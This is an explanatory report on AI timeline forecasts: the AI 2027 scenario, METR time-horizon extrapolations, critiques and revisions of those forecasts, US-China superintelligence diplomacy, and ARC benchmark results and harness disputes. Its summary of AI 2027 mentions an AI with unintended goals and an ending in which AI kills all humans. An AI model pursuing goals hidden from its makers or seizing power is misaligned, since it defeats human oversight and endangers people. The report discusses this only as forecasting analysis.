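| AI research | Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically | AI will do more of this work, but the speed-up will be slower |
| Ability | This will quickly produce systems far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task | Systems will surpass people unevenly and by less |
| Effects on society | Radical change will follow very soon, perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade | The change will be large but more gradual |

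One general reason he doubts the predicted speed is that changes this big and this fast almost never happen, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. But he thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, and that the best of them count only against the speed and scale. He therefore argues that what he calls "responsible" sceptics should admit that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

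Marcus's dispute with Coxon fits this division well, since Marcus said Coxon was wrong about timing but still found his account disconcerting. Ball's does not, because Ball thinks general intelligence is a meaningless goal and so has not accepted that AI is heading towards it. Williams would say that this kind of scepticism does not acknowledge the progress so far.

His distinction supports the 2023 claim more than the 2026 one. If the warnings are right only about direction, AI may become dangerous at some point, and preparing for that is sensible. Coxon's deadline is a claim about speed, so a sceptic can accept everything in the right-hand column of the table and still think 2030 is far too early. The direction is also less certain than Williams's title implies, because AI could improve for decades and then stop before it could overpower people.

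### Washington and Beijing adopt the word

The industry responded within days. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement, the first step in Coxon's argument, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever other companies did, that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to Hindustan Times, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

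Governments were less receptive at first. President Trump said that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

Yet by the end of the month the White House was using the word "superintelligence" in official titles. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both governments had agreed to the term. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, but in a statement a day later China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune.

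On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them (Associated Press; Forbes). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit). The same day he promised never to "stifle" AI.

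By themselves, the new titles are very weak evidence that the official view has changed since 2016, when the White House advised that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. "When superintelligence arrives" presupposes that it will arrive, but "an accord on superintelligence" does not, just as a city can have a plan for earthquakes without expecting one this decade. The accord's provisions for auditors and internal controls also do not depend on when superintelligence might arrive, because they are useful for the models that companies already sell. The officials of 2016 likewise preferred measures that were worth having whichever forecast turned out to be right.

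Trump's refusal to slow development does not show that he rejects the assumption. A president who expected superintelligence by 2030 might want to delay it, but he might also want to reach it before China does. Coxon says people at Anthropic reason in much the same way about their competitors. The voluntary terms are better evidence of doubt, because a government convinced that companies would soon build something they could not control would have a strong reason to make the audits compulsory, even if it also wanted to win the race.

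China praised the American term but chose a different name, which let it join the talks without accepting that superintelligence was their subject. In Lewis's account of conversation, a presupposition takes effect if nobody objects to it, so adopting the American term without objection could have implied that acceptance.

The word may affect policy even if it commits nobody to a date. In March, Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that human-level AI was near had given AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggested that this was partly why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had pressed Anthropic so hard over military uses of its models. Marcus cannot show what Hegseth was thinking, but the effect he describes is plausible. If officials believe Coxon's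 date and trust their own companies more than China's, Coxon's warning gives them a reason to hurry.

In November, Hinton told Channel 4 News that there was still a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and he doubted that fear of China was a good reason for Anthropic to press on. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban on improving models as one costly step that might be necessary. Someone who accepts only Williams's claim about direction has good reason to support the accord's auditors and the incident channel with China, but to want a ban now, they would also have to think Coxon might be right about the speed.

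## AI 2027: a forecast that puts numbers on the assumption

Coxon gave little argument for his deadline of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had made a much fuller case for an early date in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI goes from an unreliable assistant to superintelligence by December 2027, and the group published the forecasts behind it so that others could check them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had left OpenAI the year before. Another author, Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that an essay Kokotajlo published in 2021 could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

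The story is about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In outline:

1. AI systems learn to complete longer and longer programming tasks.
2. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.
3. OpenBrain uses it to speed up AI research. By September the company makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week.
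4. In December 2027 this produces superintelligence.

In the forecast, these advances cause both the job losses and the danger. Junior programmers struggle to find work in late 2026. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap AI that works like a remote employee, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. By October OpenBrain's latest AI can automate most white-collar jobs, but it also has goals its makers did not intend. In one of the two endings, AI kills all humans by mid-2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

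In AI 2027, the predictions of mass automation and an AI takeover both depend on the assumption that AI will become a superhuman coder. Without that assumption, only the predicted trouble for junior programmers still has support, because it happens before the superhuman coder arrives.

AI 2027 doesn't assume that present methods are enough by themselves. In its scenario, thousands of AI systems working as researchers help OpenBrain find new techniques in March 2027, such as letting a model carry its reasoning forward as rich numerical data instead of text. A later system is "arguably a completely new paradigm", though still a neural network. To refute the scenario, a critic who thinks that today's models lack an essential principle must also argue that AI won't help people find that principle soon.

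### How METR measures time horizons

The forecast that AI will complete longer coding tasks is based on work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts.

METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve has the same shape as the one Frey and Osborne used for occupations:

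*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The number *a* is higher for better models, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

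*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of the best models at the time at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) used a more cautious doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

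In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, and about 3 hours at 80%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Stronger models have come out since. To measure them, METR would need much longer tasks and skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

### From 16 hours to a year of work

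A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each.

The same calculation from the 80% horizon starts from a shorter task length, so it needs more doublings. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours, METR's curve puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. That figure is only an illustration, because a few faulty tasks can distort the curve at such extremes. The dates in the table count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

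| Success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| 80% | 3 hours | 9.4 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | 15.0 | April 2031 | January 2035 |

An error in the starting value has little effect on the date. If the true 50% horizon was 32 hours, the date shifts by one doubling time. The date depends much more on the doubling time itself and on the reliability required, which varies by job. A programmer can test code and try again if it fails, but a mistake in a legal filing may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

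All these dates also assume that the trend continues, and that an AI that can do a year-long test task can do a year of somebody's job, but METR's tasks are tidier than most work. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the main source for the scenario's dates, lists the gaps that would remain between an AI that can do month-long, clearly specified coding tasks and a superhuman coder. It then estimates how long developers would need to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates.

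| Remaining gap | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large and complex bodies of code | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about two years for Lifland and more than five for FutureSearch. The sums are crude, since adding medians doesn't give the exact median of the total and AI might speed up the work, but they show how much the date depends on things METR does not measure.

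Even a superhuman coder could not do every kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks were all software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. METR tried the method on other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, but much of the data was less robust. Programming also suits present training methods unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets from coding to everything else because its AI researchers work out how to train the missing skills, but the METR trend gives no evidence for that step.

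### titotal's critique of the model

Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on an extended version of METR's tasks. Lifland's estimate was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Lifland also gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would double faster and faster, even before AI helped with the research. In that case, the model made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before.

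In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined this model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of the critique targets that accelerating curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response by someone who had also worked with the code.

The curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

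4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. The effect on the date, starting from the model's 15-minute horizon (at 80% success), is as follows.

| Horizon required | Steady doublings | Doublings that get 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 104 months | 41 months |

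AI 2027's early date for the superhuman coder depends heavily on the assumed shape of the growth curve. Making the requirement 120 times harder delays the date by two and a half years if each doubling takes the same time, but by only four months if each takes less time than the last.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for assuming that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The trend since 2024 was faster than the trend since 2019, although they admitted that this rested on few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Both reasons are sensible, but neither supports 10% in particular. Horizons kept growing at the faster rate afterwards, as one would expect if the doubling time fell once around 2024 and then stayed constant, so this growth isn't evidence that each doubling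 is shorter than the last.

Lifland had read titotal's article for errors before it came out, and had already revised the model in response to feedback. The revision moved his median date for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in one version of the model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. titotal thought this dealt with some objections but that most remained. Lifland argued that even a flawed model is worth publishing, because readers can see where the dates come from and criticise them.

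The group later added a notice to *Timelines Forecast* that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, and an admission that a programming mistake had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The mistake had moved the median about nine months earlier. The group also replaced a graph in the scenario that showed an incorrectly generated curve.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that each curve match past data. That may be fair for a forecast that rests on many kinds of evidence, but when the shape of one curve can move the forecast by years, its fit with past data is one of the few checks available. titotal could criticize the curves this way because the AI 2027 group had published its numbers and about 300 lines of code, but nobody could do the same with Coxon's deadline.

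### Whether Kokotajlo moved to 2034

The title *AI 2027* misled many people about what the authors expected. It gives the year they thought most likely (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. This is because it could arrive decades after 2027 but not much before. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd for this reason, and said it would be proven wrong just before the forecast's warning was needed.

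In December 2025, the group published a new model. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. According to the Irish Examiner, he and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and the new forecast put superintelligence at 2034.

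Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the reports compared the old *most likely* year with output from the new model, a different kind of number. The model's website had also displayed results for Lifland's assumptions by default, and newspapers mistook these for Kokotajlo's. The three accepted some of the blame because they had not made their old medians prominent.

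Their own record of their medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, looks like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

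Kokotajlo and colleagues said in April that their medians had moved by a year and a half, and the last row subtracts that amount. The press was right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but his median for AGI had moved by two or three years, not seven, and it was never 2034. Three months later he had reversed about half of that change.

The April revision was mainly due to faster growth in METR's time horizons and the success of coding assistants. The group now tracked a milestone it called the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both medians moved slightly earlier again in August.

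The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are explicitly conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposed in September would therefore not count against them, and anyone who expects such a slowdown should expect later dates.

### The scenario compared with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group's review of its own forecast, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached roughly $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. On a test of fixing software bugs, the group had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as a corrected version of the group's model implied, but only two-thirds as fast as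 the curve the group had published by mistake.

By August 2026, the forecasters put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. They calculated that at 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They also listed predictions that had failed. China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the story, and the leading American companies were less secure than the story's OpenBrain.

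These grades are useful, but the authors chose the categories and did the marking, and the average depends on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions for 2025 one by one gives 75%, not 65%, mostly because nearly half of them concern computing power. More importantly, the grades cover the easier part of the forecast. AI 2027 warned from the start that its predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends. In the forecast, AI takes over the research in 2027, and a good record before then is weak evidence about whether that will happen as described.

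### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The AI Futures Project dated the later steps by estimating how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next, then shortening this according to how much AI would help. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 20 times faster, it takes six months. In the scenario, AI makes methods improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 4 times as fast in March 2027, 10 times in June and 50 times in September. The nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence depend almost entirely on these multipliers. The project thought events in 2027 could plausibly go five times faster or slower, which would turn nine months into about two months or nearly four years.

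The best evidence for this process comes from AI companies' own programmers, who report rapidly growing benefits. In surveys of Anthropic staff, estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in about seven months. But the two figures are hard to compare, because the first is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a different kind of average for a newer model.

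People are also poor judges of their own speed. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools from early 2025 and some without, and they worked more slowly with the tools. AI Futures Project said the scenario's starting estimate was too high partly because this trial had not yet come out. A later METR study found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought the real speedup was larger, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

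In August 2026 Kokotajlo's own estimate was that AI doubled coding speed at the leading companies. He assumed that the benefit, meaning the multiplier minus one, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the present multiplier is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest credible value, the same formula gives 44 months, or April 2030. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that this method, METR's horizons and AI companies' revenue all led to similar dates for an automated coder. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because revenue, horizons and coding speed all rise when models improve, and the same three people chose the assumptions for each. They concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the result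 of a simple version before settling his own numbers.

Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes coding four times faster, the whole project goes only 1.6 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Researchers could partly get around this by choosing experiments that need more code and less computing power. The scenario allows for the problem too. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of the superhuman coder speed up its progress only fourfold at first, because computing power is limited and extra programmers help less and less.

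The process reinforces itself only if each improvement speeds up later research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. AI 2027 accepts that a hundredfold speed-up might last only weeks before hitting limits that human researchers would have reached in five or ten years. It predicts that superintelligence will come before those limits, a judgement that no present measurement supports or refutes.

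The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, shows no acceleration yet. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was growing by 15 points a year, about the same rate Epoch AI had found from April 2024 to the end of 2025. The index's scale is arbitrary, so steady growth in the score might hide some acceleration in what AI can do. But if AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, the score would probably be rising faster by now.

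The scenario treats judgement about which experiments are worth running as the last human advantage, but that advantage may be disappearing sooner than expected. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this judgement on tasks with checkable answers. So AI is probably speeding up AI research modestly, and by more each year. The claim that this will lead to a sudden leap to superintelligence still rests largely on assumption.

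### How far other forecasts differ

*AI 2027* says in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That was the early end of what Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In March 2025 he told reporters five to ten years, and that July he told the podcaster Lex Fridman there was a 50% chance by 2030. These statements are compatible, so they don't show that he changed his mind.

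Anthropic's prediction was bolder. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that it would be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027, but that AI would by then roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies.

Larger groups give later dates. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 forecasters. For a weaker kind of general AI, it was August 2028. Lifland had answered 2041 to that question in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that assumption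 an 80% chance of being true, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

| Forecaster (2026) | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about mid-2029 |
| Metaculus | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Lifland | The same as for Kokotajlo | about mid-2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
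| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same as for the superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Matching the top experts sounds harder than beating 90% of professionals, yet Kokotajlo expects it about 20 years sooner.

People disagree about when human-level AI will arrive partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores. But someone who thinks test scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work can expect excellent scores and still give a late date, and she need not change her mind when the next model scores well.

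The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, though how far depends on how well the tests reflect real work. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who follow the test results closely, have moved their own dates both earlier and later since *AI 2027* came out. Although they started from similar evidence and built their model together, their median dates were still about four years apart in April 2026.

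## The ARC tests: can present methods learn what is new?

People who distrust AI test scores often suspect that a model does well because it has practised on similar questions. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC test to prevent this. Language models did badly on it for five years, and he took this as evidence that making them larger would not produce human-level intelligence. By November 2026 the best models scored above 95% on all three versions of the test, but people still disagree about whether present methods or something new achieved this.

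### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers can "buy" skill by giving it expert knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without his formal mathematics, the idea is roughly:

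intelligence ≈ skill at unfamiliar tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill from the same starting knowledge, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each example in a puzzle is a pair of grids. In one puzzle, the first grid shows the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and the second shows the line continuing until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. After seeing a few pairs, the test-taker gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, cell by cell, without being told the rule. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but Chollet allowed three attempts.

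Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help, and about three examples are far too few to train a neural network in the usual way. The puzzles require no language or general knowledge, only ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with or learn very early, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC. He also thought that a program that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called these claims "highly speculative", because ARC might have shortcuts.

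### Three versions in seven years

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the test and has published two harder versions. The last column of this table comes from ARC Prize's *Results* as of November 2026.

| Version | Early AI scores | Evidence that people can do it | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% for the winner of the first competition, in 2020 | At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle | 98.5% |
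| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0.0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Over 400 untrained people tried the puzzles | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% for the best model | At least two of ten people completed each game | 100% |

The 2020 winner was a program that searched through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models improved much more slowly, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering.

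ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined more rules in each puzzle, so that an average puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The launch scores in the table come from eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%, and a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, according to ARC Prize. That system used a refinement loop, in which a program has the model propose a solution, checks it against the examples and prompts the model for a better one.

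Some of this rise may have come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could defeat the original design. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles are really new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which published the paper, believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the colour that ARC assigns to each number, although nobody had told the model about ARC or its colours.

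ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim by trying things. Each level builds on earlier ones. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, so that practising on the public games helps less.

The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of moves the AI made with the number a fairly good human player made on a first attempt:

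level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the opening tutorial is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the tutorial in every game, using nearly four times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.5%, the best model's score at launch.

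ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It kept only games that at least two of its ten testers completed, so the average person could still score below 100%. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimated from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Scores rose quickly after the launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which program connected it to the games.

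### Why Astra has two scores

A language model only produces text in response to text, so it can't play a game by itself. A separate program, called a harness, describes the screen to the model, carries out the model's chosen move, and controls how much of the earlier play the model sees on the next turn. ARC Prize gave every company's model the same simple harness so that the scores would reflect the model and not the skill of the people who set it up.

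In July 2026 OpenAI complained that this harness handicapped its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

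ARC Prize then tested Astra on two harnesses. On the standard one, which passes on only the notes a model writes, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. On the other, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long records, it scored 99.9% at a slightly lower setting (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and the run cost less.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that news reports, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter supplies no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep what it has worked out. By contrast, researchers at Duke University supplied part of the strategy in their harness, which they built with some of the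 public games in view. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter's score is more relevant for judging what AI can do. People use these models with their memory switched on, and a human player would also do badly if she forgot her reasoning after every move.

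### How Chollet's views changed

In 2019 Chollet wanted researchers to turn from training ever-larger networks to program synthesis, in which an AI writes a short program that explains the examples. In a 2024 podcast, he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, but by then it no longer reflected his views well.

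He had started to revise them when o3 appeared. He called its result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate for reaching AGI from about ten years to about five, which puts it around 2030. In February 2026, in a post quoted in a Hacker News thread, he expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and faster if the big labs trained for it directly.

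Chollet has never changed his view that pretraining alone cannot teach a model to handle what is new. His main evidence, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, is that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, despite being far larger than its predecessors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), the summary of a conference talk, he wrote that pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". According to the ARC Prize Foundation, models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

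He also came to read much less into a high score on the test. In 2019 he speculated that a program with human-level ARC scores could do a wide range of human tasks. By 2026 his foundation described the reasoning models that had passed the first version as showing "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning a very modest ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, when the test came out, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Six months later ARC Prize agreed that Astra was real progress, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize pointed out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it had always said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

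Believers in rapid progress can reasonably complain that the test keeps changing. The foundation says openly that it designs each version to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. That is a sensible way to guide research, but it means a low score on a new version shows only that its designers found something AI does badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related doubt, that ARC may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle and not general intelligence. This doubt applies to high scores as much as to low ones. Results from late 2026 give it some support. In October a DeepSeek model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

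### What counts as a present method

Developers made several additions to the basic language model between GPT-4o, which scored 5%, and Astra, which scored 99.9%. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. They had it search for answers by proposing many solutions and improving the ones that nearly worked. They also let it write and run its own programs, gave it other tools, and let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

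A sceptic can say that these additions prove her right, because larger models alone did not solve the first version of ARC. The foundation also wrote in *ARC Prize 2025*, its technical report of January 2026, that the third version would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. Someone who accepts the assumption can reply that Astra is still a large neural network trained on data and by reinforcement learning, and that its developers found what was missing within months.

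The sceptic and the believer are describing the same events, but they define "present methods" differently. The sceptic means the recipe of about 2023, which was mostly pretraining, while the believer means whatever the leading companies do. The sceptic's definition makes her claim true but of little use for predicting when human-level intelligence will arrive, since the companies never promised to stop at that recipe. Under the believer's definition, nothing could show that present methods were not enough, because every successful addition would count as a refinement of them.

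Reasoning training supports the believer's side under the definition used here, large neural networks improved mainly by computation and refinement. Reinforcement learning and neural networks were both decades old, and nobody had to discover a new principle. But the change was bigger than the word "refinement" suggests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats reasoning before answering as a second paradigm, and this reasoning raised ARC scores much more than making models larger had.

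It would be fairer to settle the dispute by fixing the list of present methods at a given date. The methods available at the end of 2023 failed on ARC. A list fixed at the end of 2026 includes reasoning, search, tools and summarised memory, so the question becomes whether AI still lacks anything that these methods cannot supply.

### Five things that may still be missing

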